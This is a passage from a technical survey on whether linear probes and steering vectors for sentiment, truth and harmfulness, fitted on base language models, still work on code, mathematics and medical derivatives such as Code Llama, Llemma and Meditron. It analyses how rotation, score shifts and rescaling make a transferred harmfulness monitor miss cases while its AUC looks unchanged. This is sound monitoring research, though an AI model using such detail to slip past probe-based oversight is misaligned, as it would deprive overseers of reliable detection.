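# Concept directions in language models after continued pretraining on code, mathematics and medicine

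## Continued pretraining and the directions people want to reuse

A large language model converts text into vectors of numbers before it predicts the next word, and simple tools can detect properties of the text in those vectors. One such tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal vector as input and returns, for instance, the probability that a statement is true. Suppose someone has trained a truth probe or a harmfulness probe on Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, and wants to use it on Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on source code. The probe will run because the two models have layers of the same shape. But its output may no longer track truth or harm, since the later training changed the weights that produce the vectors.

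Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an existing model on a large new corpus, usually billions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The existing model is the base model, and a model trained from its weights is a derivative. Code Llama is a derivative of Llama 2, and there are many other derivatives for mathematics and medicine.

Training a new probe for each derivative model would often take little effort. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a usable sentiment direction in a small model with sixty English adjectives, thirty positive and thirty negative. Reusing an existing direction looks more attractive when labelled examples are scarce or sensitive, as they can be for harmful requests, or when one organisation hosts dozens of derivatives of the same base model and wants a single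 monitor for all of them.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

All the models discussed here are transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. For each token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds a contribution to it:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, called the activation, and $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is what the layer computes from this token and the ones before it. The 7B (seven-billion-parameter) version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 entries (Hui, Yang and colleagues, *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, 2024).

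A concept direction is a direction in this space along which examples with and without some concept differ. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means. Take a set $P$ of texts that have the concept and a set $N$ of texts that lack it, write $a_x$ for the activation of text $x$ at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_x \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_x$$

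A linear probe reaches a direction by training. It computes

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a_x + b)}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p(x)$ is high on $P$ and low on $N$. The normalised weights $w/\lVert w \rVert$ are then a concept direction too. A common score for a probe is its AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.

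Both of these tools leave the model alone. A steering vector changes what the model does. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activation at some layer by

$$a \;\leftarrow\; a + \alpha v$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. Tigges and colleagues started a glowing film review, added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction at the first layer, and got completions that turned steadily more negative while staying coherent.

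A probe is defined partly by its layer and token position, which is easy to forget when moving it between models. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a model that was classifying sentences from film reviews and found that 76% of its above-chance accuracy disappeared. Nearly half of that loss came from commas alone, since the model had gathered the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation. Commas have different uses in source code, so it is a plausible conjecture that heavy training on code could change where a model stores the sentiment of a sentence, even if the direction stayed the same.

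### Sentiment, truth and harmfulness

The sentiment direction has positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Tigges and colleagues found it in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models, using five methods that gave broadly similar directions. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine between the difference of means and the probe's direction was 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular), and the least similar pair of methods had a cosine of 0.73. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up a test of whether one direction covers every kind of text in the more recent Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The test fits a sentiment direction on some texts, compares it with the average sentiment difference in held-out texts of varying tone and audience, then removes it and checks whether the remainder still sorts by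 tone and audience. If it does, that would matter for a model trained on a new kind of text, because a probe fitted on everyday prose may depend partly on the kind of text as well as on sentiment.

A truth direction comes from the same method, with true statements in $P$ and false ones in $N$. True statements also tend to be more familiar strings of words, so a direction fitted on one topic can capture familiarity as well as truth. It therefore makes sense to test the direction on topics absent from the training set.

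A harmfulness direction separates requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon, from harmless requests of similar form. It concerns the content of the request and is different from a refusal direction, which a base model with no assistant training may barely have.

### Three questions about an old direction

To ask whether a direction "still works" on a derivative is to run together three questions that call for different experiments.

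1. Can some linear probe still read the concept? To find out, train a new probe on the derivative's own activations. This is the derivative's own probe.
2. Does the old probe still read it? Here the experimenter keeps $w$ and $b$ from the base model and applies them unchanged to the derivative's activations. This is a transferred probe, and the own probe is its natural reference.
3. Does the old steering vector still change behaviour? The test is to add $\alpha v$ from the base model to the derivative's activations and measure the output.

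If a transferred probe succeeds on a derivative, the concept is linearly readable there, since the old probe is linear. A failed transfer doesn't show that the concept isn't linearly readable, because the derivative could represent truth just as clearly as before along a direction that the old probe misses. A probe trained on the derivative itself would then score well while the transferred one did badly.

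Steering needs separate evidence, because reading and steering can come apart even inside one model. Tigges and colleagues tested this by directional patching: they ran Pythia-1.4B on a text, then replaced the part of its activation along the sentiment direction with the value from a text of opposite sentiment. On template reviews like those used to find it, the difference-of-means direction flipped the model's verdict in 81.8% of cases. On real film reviews the figure was 17.4%, and for the probe's direction it was 16.8%. A direction which the researchers had optimised for its effect on the output, instead of for telling positive from negative, flipped 53.5% of the real reviews. Yet when they used the directions merely to sort words in GPT-2, the probe's direction was the most accurate of the five, at 89% against 86% for the output-optimised one. (GPT-4 supplied the labels for that sorting,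 with only a cursory human check.)

A weak steering effect in a derivative model is hard to interpret alone, because the vector may have become less effective during continued pretraining or always been weak. A fair test compares the effect with that of the same vector in the base model and that of a new vector computed from the derivative.

### How the derivatives came about

Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Every Code Llama model starts from Llama 2 weights of the same size and trains on 500 billion more tokens, or a trillion for the 70B model (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, *Code Llama*, 2023). A short stage on long documents follows, which adds about 6 billion tokens for the 7B model and 20 billion for the 13B, judging by its step counts. A Python variant trains on another 100 billion tokens. Meta also trained a 34B Llama 2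 but withheld it when it released the other sizes, so outsiders could not use the original release to fit a probe on the base model of Code Llama 34B.

Llemma, a mathematics model from Princeton, EleutherAI and others, starts from Code Llama, which itself starts from Llama 2. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports 200 billion training tokens for the 7B model and 50 billion for the 34B. Adding Code Llama's 500 billion puts the two models 700 billion and 550 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. The 200 billion is a little high, because the 7B run broke down after 42,000 of 48,000 planned steps, or 168 billion tokens at 4 million per step. With Code Llama's long-document stage included, the 7B model is roughly 675 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. Applying a Llama 2 probe to Llemma tests it across two successive specialisations, first code and then mathematics. A failure would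 not show which one was responsible, but the probe can also be tested on Code Llama, the intermediate model.

Alibaba's Qwen team made both of its specialists from Qwen2.5. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of over a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, exam questions and synthetic problems. The previous generation, Qwen2-Math, started from intermediate checkpoints of Qwen2, saved before that model's training had finished. Comparing it with the released Qwen2 therefore mixes the effect of the mathematics with the effect of whatever Qwen2 learned after those checkpoints. Qwen2.5-Math avoids this problem because it starts from the Qwen2.5 base models. However, *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5's own pretraining on 18 trillion tokens already included data from the mathematics and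 code projects. If so, the new corpus was less new to Qwen2.5 than a corpus of code was to Llama 2 (which had also seen some code), and a direction that persists in the Qwen family may have had an easier test.

The medical models are smaller efforts, and their token counts need more careful reading. Meditron, from EPFL in Lausanne, continues Llama 2 on a 48.1-billion-token medical corpus, with 1.4 billion tokens held out for validation (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023, *MEDITRON-70B*). Me-LLaMA also starts from Llama 2 and uses 129 billion tokens of biomedical papers, hospital notes and general text. *Me-LLaMA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the earlier PMC-LLaMA with 79 billion tokens, which is the size of PMC-LLaMA's corpus rather than the number of tokens it was trained on. *PMC-LLaMA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that each batch mixed textbooks, papers and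 general text in the ratio 15:4:1, and that training stopped after five passes over 4 billion tokens of textbooks. That makes 20 billion textbook tokens, and the ratio implies about 5.3 billion more from papers and 1.3 billion from general text. The total is roughly 27 billion, a third of the listed figure.

*BioMistral* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2024) started its medical training from Mistral 7B Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. A probe fitted on the plain Mistral 7B would therefore have to still work after both the instruction training and the medical training.

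*ProofNet* (2023) introduces ProofGPT, a set of Pythia models trained further on mathematical text. These models are old and small, but Pythia is one of the families in which Tigges and colleagues located the sentiment direction, so the family has both a published direction and a mathematics derivative. *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes more recent derivatives that generate text by diffusion, refining many positions together instead of writing one token after another. They were trained on about 50 or 100 billion tokens, half of them code. Because their training objective is different, they fall outside the definition of continued pretraining used here, but the table includes them as a recent related case.

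| Derivative | Starting model | Added tokens | Data mixture | Tokenizer and positions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, 13B, 34B | Llama 2, same sizes | 500B | 85% code, 8% text about code, 7% general text | Llama 2 tokenizer plus four infilling tokens; RoPE base 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Rozière and colleagues |
| Code Llama 70B | Llama 2 70B | 1T | Same data | As above | Rozière and colleagues |
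| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | 200B stated; 168B by step count | 95% mathematical papers, web pages and code; 3% GitHub code; 2% general text | RoPE base back to 10,000 | Azerbayev and colleagues |
| Llemma 34B | Code Llama 34B | 50B | As for 7B | RoPE base stays at 1,000,000 | Azerbayev and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, 7B, 72B | Qwen2.5, same sizes | Over 1T | Mathematical web text, books, code, exam questions, synthetic problems; no shares stated | 4K-token context | Yang and colleagues |
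| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B to 32B | Qwen2.5 | 5.5T | 70% code, 20% general text, 10% mathematics | Extra tokens for infilling and repositories; RoPE base 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Hui and colleagues |
| Meditron 7B, 70B | Llama 2, same sizes | 46.7B | 87% medical papers, 12% abstracts, 1% general text, 0.2% clinical guidelines | Extra tokens for citations, figures and formulas; 2,048-token context for the 7B | Hernández Cano and colleagues |
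| PMC-LLaMA 7B, 13B | The first LLaMA | About 27B | 75% textbooks, 20% papers, 5% general text | 2,048-token context | Wu and colleagues |
| Me-LLaMA 13B, 70B | Llama 2, same sizes | 129B | 75% biomedical papers, 5% clinical notes, 20% general text | No change described | Xie and colleagues |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 3B, about 1.5 passes | PubMed Central papers | Mistral tokenizer; 2,048-token context | Labrak and colleagues |
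| dQwen3.5 | Qwen3.5, going by the name | About 50B or 100B | 50% code, 15% mathematics, the rest other text | Diffusion objective | *dQwen3.5* |

### What changes between base model and derivative

Qwen2.5-Coder's extra training is over a thousand times longer than BioMistral's. The order changes somewhat when the extra training is measured relative to the base model's original training. Code Llama adds 25% to Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens (50% for the 70B model), Qwen2.5-Coder adds about 30% to Qwen2.5's 18 trillion, Qwen2.5-Math and Me-LLaMA each add about 6%, and Meditron adds a little over 2%. Most of these projects also raised the learning rate again at the start, a step called rewarming, which may matter as much as the number of tokens. "Training experiments on rewarmed learning rates" covers this step.

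Continued pretraining can change a model's behaviour even when the token count is small. BioMistral scored higher than its starting model on eight of ten medical tests, but its accuracy on PubMedQA, where the model answers a research question from an abstract with yes, no or maybe, fell from 72.2% to 37.6%. When Labrak and colleagues blended BioMistral's weights with those of Mistral 7B Instruct, accuracy recovered to 68.1%. Perhaps the medical training had disrupted how the model answers more than what it knows. This matters for testing steering vectors, because the outputs used to measure steering can shift for reasons unrelated to the concept.

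Nearly all the teams mixed in some general text to stop the model from forgetting, a practice called replay when the added data resemble the original pretraining data. Hui and colleagues could draw on Qwen2.5's own pretraining corpus. Azerbayev and colleagues used a public substitute because Meta has not disclosed Llama 2's data, and the Meditron and Me-LLaMA teams did the same. The share of general text affects what a model can still do. A 7B model that Hui and colleagues trained on code alone scored 42.8 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while one trained on a mixture with 20% text and 10% mathematics scored 62.9. Concept directions for ordinary prose might benefit in the same way, but this is an extrapolation from test scores, which depend on far more than a few directions.

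Changes to the tokenizer cause the least trouble. Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder keep the base vocabulary and add a handful of markers, mostly for infilling, in which the model predicts a missing middle part of a file from the text on either side. Ordinary English therefore splits into the same tokens as before, and an experimenter can compare each model's activations with its base model's token by token. But infilling does change the training text. In the models trained on it, Rozière and colleagues cut up and reordered documents with a probability of 0.9, so those models saw most of their text out of its natural order.

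Positional encoding needs a closer look. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use rotary embeddings (RoPE), which turn certain vectors inside the attention mechanism by an angle that grows with the token's position. The entries of a $d$-dimensional vector turn in pairs, and pair $i$ turns by

$$\theta_i = \theta^{-2i/d}$$

radians per token, where $\theta$ is the base value in the table. Raising $\theta$ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 slows a pair in the middle of the range from 0.01 to 0.001 radians per token and leaves the fastest pair as it was. Rozière and colleagues did this so that attention would favour nearby tokens less and the model could handle long files. The turning applies to the query and key vectors with which attention matches tokens to one another, and never to the residual stream directly, so it does not by itself turn a concept direction. It does change how much information from distant tokens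 arrives at the position where the probe takes its reading. For short test sentences the effect is probably slight. Llemma 7B is convenient here, since Azerbayev and colleagues returned it to Llama 2's value of 10,000 before training, whereas Llemma 34B kept the larger one.

Even a clear result on one of these pairs would not identify its cause. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that Code Llama was trained on more code than Llama 2 but also had more training overall, so comparing the models cannot separate the two effects. They instead trained small models from scratch, varying the share of code while holding the total amount of data constant. For concept directions, the corresponding control would be a second model built from Llama 2, trained on 500 billion further tokens of general text with the same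 schedule as Code Llama. If a truth probe trained on Llama 2 failed equally on both models, the failure could not be attributed to the code.

### Why instruction tuning is a different test

Many people know derivatives mainly as chat models, which are made by instruction tuning, or training on examples of requests and good responses. Evidence that a direction carries over from a base model to its chat version is relevant here, but instruction tuning involves much less training than continued pretraining. Code Llama's instruction-tuned versions at 7B, 13B and 34B received about 5 billion tokens after the main run of 500 billion, or 1% as many. For the supervised stage of Llama 2's chat models, Touvron and colleagues collected 27,540 examples and made two passes over them, before reinforcement learning from human preferences. PMC-LLaMA's instruction set has 202 million tokens, and three passes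 over it amount to about 2.3% of the preceding medical training.

The objective differs too, and Wu and colleagues write out both versions. In continued pretraining the loss covers every token $u_i$ of the text:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(u_i \mid u_{<i})$$

In instruction tuning the sum runs only over the tokens of the response $R$, with the instruction $I$ given:

$$L = -\sum_{u_i \in R} \log p(u_i \mid u_{<i}, I)$$

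Instruction tuning doesn't penalize the model for predicting the user's words badly, though its activations on those words can still change because the response depends on them through attention. Continued pretraining, by contrast, trains the model to predict every token of a medical paper or a Python file. Instruction tuning can also train fewer weights. Xie and colleagues trained all of Me-LLaMA's weights in the medical stage, then did the instruction tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small additional matrices.

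The distinction between raw documents and written dialogues in training data has blurred. Yang and colleagues had a language model write question-and-answer pairs for their mathematics corpus, and the mixture for *dQwen3.5* includes instruction-style data that Nvidia released for blending into pretraining. A model trained further on such data may pick up some of the manner of an assistant before anyone has tuned it to be one. This complicates the use of harmfulness probes in particular, because part of any change could come from the dialogues in the corpus, and the label "continued pretraining" would hide this.

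## What geometry predicts for an old probe or steering vector

A transferred probe applies a fixed formula to activations that have changed, so geometry alone settles part of what can happen to it. Suppose continued pretraining turns each activation $x$ of the base model into

$$x' = Ax + t$$

where the matrix $A$ rotates or stretches the space and the vector $t$ shifts every activation equally. Real training is messier, since it can move different texts in different ways, but this simple case covers the main possibilities. The old probe's score on the derivative is then

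$$w \cdot x' + b = (A^{\top} w) \cdot x + (w \cdot t + b)$$

These scores equal those that a different probe, with weights $A^{\top}w$ and offset $w \cdot t + b$, would give on the base model, so the old probe works only as well after the continued pretraining as this other probe would have worked before it.

A model's behaviour doesn't reveal whether such a change has occurred. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that two models with identical output scores on every input can still differ in their last-layer activations, though under some technical conditions only by an invertible map of this kind. A new probe can undo the map and reproduce the old probe's scores, but the old probe isn't guaranteed to give the same scores on the new activations. Good results on general benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an old probe still works on a derivative model.

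### The cost of a rotation

Take two classes, say true and false statements, whose activations form round Gaussian clouds. Both clouds have the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and their means lie a distance $d'\sigma$ apart, so $d'$ is the separation in units of the spread. The best probe for these classes points along the line between the means. AUC depends on the difference between the scores of a random true statement and a random false one. That difference is itself Gaussian, with mean $d'\sigma$ and spread $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and therefore

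$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Now let the transferred probe make an angle $\theta$ with the line between the derivative's class means. Along $w$, the distance between the means shrinks to $d'\sigma\cos\theta$. The spread along $w$ is still $\sigma$, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The transferred probe therefore keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation:

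$$d'_{\text{transferred}} = d'\cos\theta$$

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives this rule as a reference point for measured transfers.

An AUC of 0.90 means a separation of about 1.81. A rotation of 35° leaves 1.48 of it and an AUC of 0.85. At 60° half the separation remains and the AUC is 0.74, and at 80° it is 0.59. At 90° the probe is guessing, and beyond that it ranks the classes the wrong way round. The same arithmetic for weaker and stronger probes gives:

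| AUC of the derivative's own probe | Separation $d'$ | Transferred, 17° | 35° | 60° | 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

A small rotation of a concept direction only slightly weakens an old probe or steering vector, because the cosine is nearly flat close to zero. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° in distilled and instruction-tuned models (discussed in "Tests of base-model probes on derivatives"). The cosines of these angles are 0.96 and 0.82, so the predicted loss is small.

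The separation may also change during training, so an unchanged AUC doesn't prove that the direction stayed the same. If the separation grows by 22%, for example, a 35° rotation leaves the transferred probe's AUC at 0.90, while the derivative's own probe reaches 0.94.

### Shifts, changes of scale and the threshold

If training moves both classes by the same amount along $w$, every score changes by the same number, $w \cdot t$, so the order of the scores and the AUC stay the same. But a monitor decides yes or no by comparing each score with a fixed threshold, so the shift can change its decisions.

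In the example with an AUC of 0.90, the best threshold lies midway between the two means, 0.91 spreads from each. It classifies 82% of each class correctly, so balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) is 0.82. If both classes shift upwards by half their separation, the false statements are centred on the threshold and the probe labels half of them true. It now labels 96% of the true statements correctly, up from 82%, but balanced accuracy drops to 0.73. A shift by the full separation lowers balanced accuracy to 0.59, while the AUC stays at 0.90.

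A change of scale can do similar damage. Suppose $w \cdot x$ averages 10 for false statements and 11.81 for true ones, with a spread of 1 and a threshold at 10.91. If every activation grows by 10%, the averages become 11 and 12.99. The average for false statements is now just above the old threshold, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.72. The AUC is again unaffected, because multiplying every activation by the same positive number preserves their order. The growth does more harm when the two classes lie far from zero compared with the distance between them.

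A probe's threshold can fail on new data even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set thresholds for four base-model probes so that each caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of alarming-sounding prompts. At these thresholds, the probes caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because they gave those prompts lower scores. A derivative that shifts the scores would cause the same problem, and a study that reports only AUC would miss it.

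### Movements the probe cannot register

The score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along $w$, so adding a vector perpendicular to $w$ does not change it. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, there are 4,095 independent perpendicular directions. Lee and Kondor define the probe-invisible subspace as the directions on which every probe in a set returns zero. They argue that moving probes between models requires matching only what remains after factoring out this subspace.

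Some rotations of the concept direction also leave the gap between the class means along the probe $w$ unchanged. With round classes, the best probe lies along the difference of means, so any rotation of that difference away from the probe shrinks the gap. Real classes spread further in some directions than in others, and a trained probe leans away from the noisy ones. Suppose $w$ ends up 45° from the difference of means. The difference of means could then rotate around $w$, staying 45° from it, and after half a turn it would be perpendicular to its original position. The gap along $w$ would stay the same throughout, but someone who measured only the rotation would report 90° and expect the probe to be useless.

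For classes that aren't round, the separation along $w$ is

$$d'(w) = \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the derivative's class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction. With round classes this reduces to the cosine rule. Otherwise the transferred probe can keep a larger or smaller share than $\cos\theta$.

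A transferred probe loses more separation when a rotation adds noise along the direction it reads. If the classes spread ten times as far along one perpendicular direction as along $w$, and the whole space rotates by 10° in the plane of the two, the probe's separation falls by half and an AUC of 0.90 drops to 0.74. If the spread were equal in every direction, the same drop would take a 60° rotation. A new probe trained after the rotation would still reach 0.90.

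The cosine rule instead underestimates the old probe when only the difference of means turns by 35°, towards a direction in which the classes spread three times as widely. A new probe gains little from such a noisy direction, so the old one keeps 97% of the new one's separation, compared with the 82% that the rule predicts.

In Tsatsos's four distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, while the angles predicted 82% to 86%. Two of the four instruction-tuned models fell slightly below the prediction. This is weak evidence for a general pattern, because only one distilled model exceeded the prediction by more than its error margin. The error margins are also too narrow, since the repeated tests shared most of their training data.

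The variance is spread more unevenly in some models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in some models, apparently including Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of directions to account for that much. On this evidence, the cosine rule may be a poorer guide for the small Qwen derivatives than for the Llama ones.

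### Choosing coordinates for an angle

A rotation of 35° means little unless we know which coordinates it was measured in. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows why with small image classifiers. Cain multiplied the activations before the final layer by an invertible matrix and that layer's weights by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so the predictions were identical, but the cosines between activations moved by 0.13 on average in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one for small photographs.

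A derivative model is a milder case because it starts from the base model's weights. The two models begin with the same coordinates, and ordinary training does not mix those coordinates arbitrarily. But the scale of individual coordinates can drift, and a few may be very large from the start.

Llama 2 7B, the base model of Code Llama 7B and Meditron 7B, has such coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of about 2,600 there, against a median size of 0.2. These extremes occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. When the researchers fixed them at their average values, accuracy on a set of standard tests stayed at 69%, so they carry next to no information about the particular text. (Setting them to zero wrecked the model.)

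A one-sentence statement often has its first full stop at the end, which is a natural place to read a truth probe. Suppose the largest value there varies by 141 from text to text, the figure Sun and colleagues give for the model's largest activation. With 100 texts per class, the difference of means would have a random error of about $141\sqrt{2/100} \approx 20$ in that coordinate. If the classes differed by 0.1 in each of the other coordinates, those differences would have a combined length of only 6.4. The raw direction would be mostly noise from a single coordinate, and its raw cosine with the derivative's direction would largely reflect noise in both.

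Older models have a related weakness. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five coordinates dominated the cosines between activations in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. To correct this, they standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean helps when comparing activations themselves, because a component common to all of them makes unrelated texts look alike, as *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports. Concept directions computed as a difference of means have already cancelled any common component, so only the division matters for them.

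Tsatsos measured the cosine between the base and distilled directions for the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair in three ways. Raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts he held out. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave a stable 0.820, and dividing each model's by its own gave 0.825. Using the base model's standard deviations for both is better for measuring rotation because it puts both directions in one coordinate system. He also compared the weights of old and new probes and got lower cosines, between 0.67 and 0.77 without scaling. These understate the agreement, because two separately trained probes can differ even if the underlying direction has not moved.

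One could also whiten the activations with a linear change of coordinates that makes them spread equally in all directions. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, whitening by that covariance makes the cosine rule exact. But estimating a covariance in 4,096 dimensions takes many texts, and whitening can itself make unrelated directions look perpendicular.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, their cosine averages zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses as its baseline. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this near-perpendicularity weakens claims that right angles between separate concepts are meaningful.

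Real activations don't fill the space evenly, so chance cosines are somewhat larger. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the contributions of a Llama layer cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions, and that the cosines between neighbouring layers' contributions on different tokens have a standard deviation of 0.033. With that spread, a cosine of 0.17 between an old and a new concept direction would still be about five standard deviations from chance, so the two would clearly be related. But the direction would have rotated by 80°, and the old probe would be close to useless, with an AUC of 0.59 in the example above.

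### Reading and writing

A steering vector adds something to the activations, and the geometry of adding differs from the geometry of reading. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, set out the difference. If training maps $x$ to $Ax + t$, a steering vector and a probe must change as follows to keep their meaning:

$$v \to Av \qquad\qquad w \to A^{-\top}w$$

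A pure rotation turns the probe and the steering vector in the same way, but stretching can turn them in different directions. In two dimensions, let the steering vector $v$ and the probe $w$ both be $(1, 1)$, and let training double the first coordinate. The steering vector should become $(2, 1)$, because the distance between the classes has doubled in that coordinate. The probe should become $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 1)$, because it has to halve the doubled coordinate to return the same score. The two vectors are now 37° apart, although the model has lost no information. A good result for an old probe therefore doesn't show that the steering vector that came with it still works.

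Steering also depends on more of the network. Let $y$ be some feature of the output, such as how much likelier the model makes "good" than "bad" as the next word. For a small push $\alpha v$ at some layer,

$$\text{change in } y \approx \alpha\,(g \cdot v)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to the activation at that layer. All the later layers help to determine $g$. A probe at layer 15 is unaffected by anything training does to layer 16 and above, whereas a steering vector at layer 15 works only if those layers still respond to it. In principle, then, a derivative could keep a readable truth direction and stop using it, or write truth along a new direction while its later layers still react to the old one.

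Tigges and colleagues' patching results, described earlier, showed that a direction can classify well but steer poorly within a single model. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses steering tests for this reason, since probes often pick up features that play no causal role.

The strength $\alpha$ needs adjusting too. A vector of length 5 is a tenth of an activation of length 50 but only a twentieth of one of length 100. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore scales the vector to length one and sets its strength as a fraction $c$ of the activation's length:

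$$x \leftarrow x + c\,\lVert x \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Expressing steering strength as a fraction of activation length makes a base model and its derivative easier to compare. At tokens with massive activations, one or two coordinates account for nearly all of the length. Including these tokens in the average could make the push far too strong at other tokens, so an experimenter should leave them out. Even the right length won't help if the later layers have stopped responding to the vector.

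### Forgetting as a change in features

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, build a general account of forgetting out of similar geometry. They write an activation as a sum of feature vectors $\phi_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i(x)$ with which the feature is present in the input:

$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Later parts of the network recover each feature with a readout vector, much as a linear probe would. Further training can rotate a feature vector or change its length, and either change can put it out of line with its readout. Fitting a new readout then repairs the damage. The more serious possibility is that the feature loses capacity, which they define as

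$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Two equally long features at 60° to each other each have a capacity of 0.8. If one of them shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Lost capacity limits every linear readout at that layer, including newly trained ones.

A transferred probe still uses the readout learned on the original model. If a probe trained on the derivative model also performs badly, the feature itself has probably become harder to read.

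Masip and colleagues also study which features are at risk, using a simplified model in which training adjusts the feature vectors directly. A feature that never occurs in the new data gets no gradient, so it doesn't change. The features most at risk are those that do occur but contribute differently to the new task, or not at all. If this roughly carries over to continued pretraining, a sentiment direction might be safer when the new corpus contains no sentiment than when sentiment is common but doesn't help predict the next token. This is a conjecture, because a language model's features share weights and can't be adjusted one by one.

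Their first experiments trained a toy network, with 80 features packed into 20 dimensions, on five tasks in turn. When the tasks shared some features and used them in unrelated ways, the original readouts lost 26% of their performance and newly fitted probes lost 12%. When the tasks shared all their features and used them identically, the original readouts lost 21% and the new probes lost almost nothing. The feature vectors had grown longer, so the original readouts measured the features' strength incorrectly. CKA, a measure of similarity between whole representations explained in the next section, stayed high in this case. Deeper toy networks forgot more, even when the tasks had no features in common.

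The second test used a small vision transformer that learned ten kinds of image, two at a time. Its accuracy on earlier pairs fell as training went on. Masip and colleagues tracked its features between stages with a crosscoder, a tool that learns a single dictionary of features for several versions of a model. They then rebuilt the classifier for each earlier pair from the feature vectors in their new positions. This should have restored accuracy if misaligned readouts were the only cause of the loss, but it did so only for the first pair and barely helped the others. The vectors for the important features had become shorter, and they conclude that this fading caused most of the accuracy loss.

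None of this involved a language model, and a crosscoder's features are only approximations. The training was also harsher than continued pretraining in one respect, because each new task completely replaced the old one, while most of the code, mathematics and medical corpora retain some general text and the objective remains next-token prediction. The vision result is still a reason not to assume that a new probe will always recover what an old one has lost. The layer being probed may also matter, because the fading occurred in the penultimate layer, while the features in two earlier layers grew longer as training continued.

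## Comparisons of whole models: weights and representations

Most published measurements of how much Code Llama and Llemma differ from Llama 2 come from research on detecting copied models. An auditor with access to the weights may want to check a company's claim that it trained a model from scratch. A good test for this purpose gives the same result after 5 million tokens of further training as after 500 billion, which makes it a poor measure of how much the model has changed.

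### Matching hidden units

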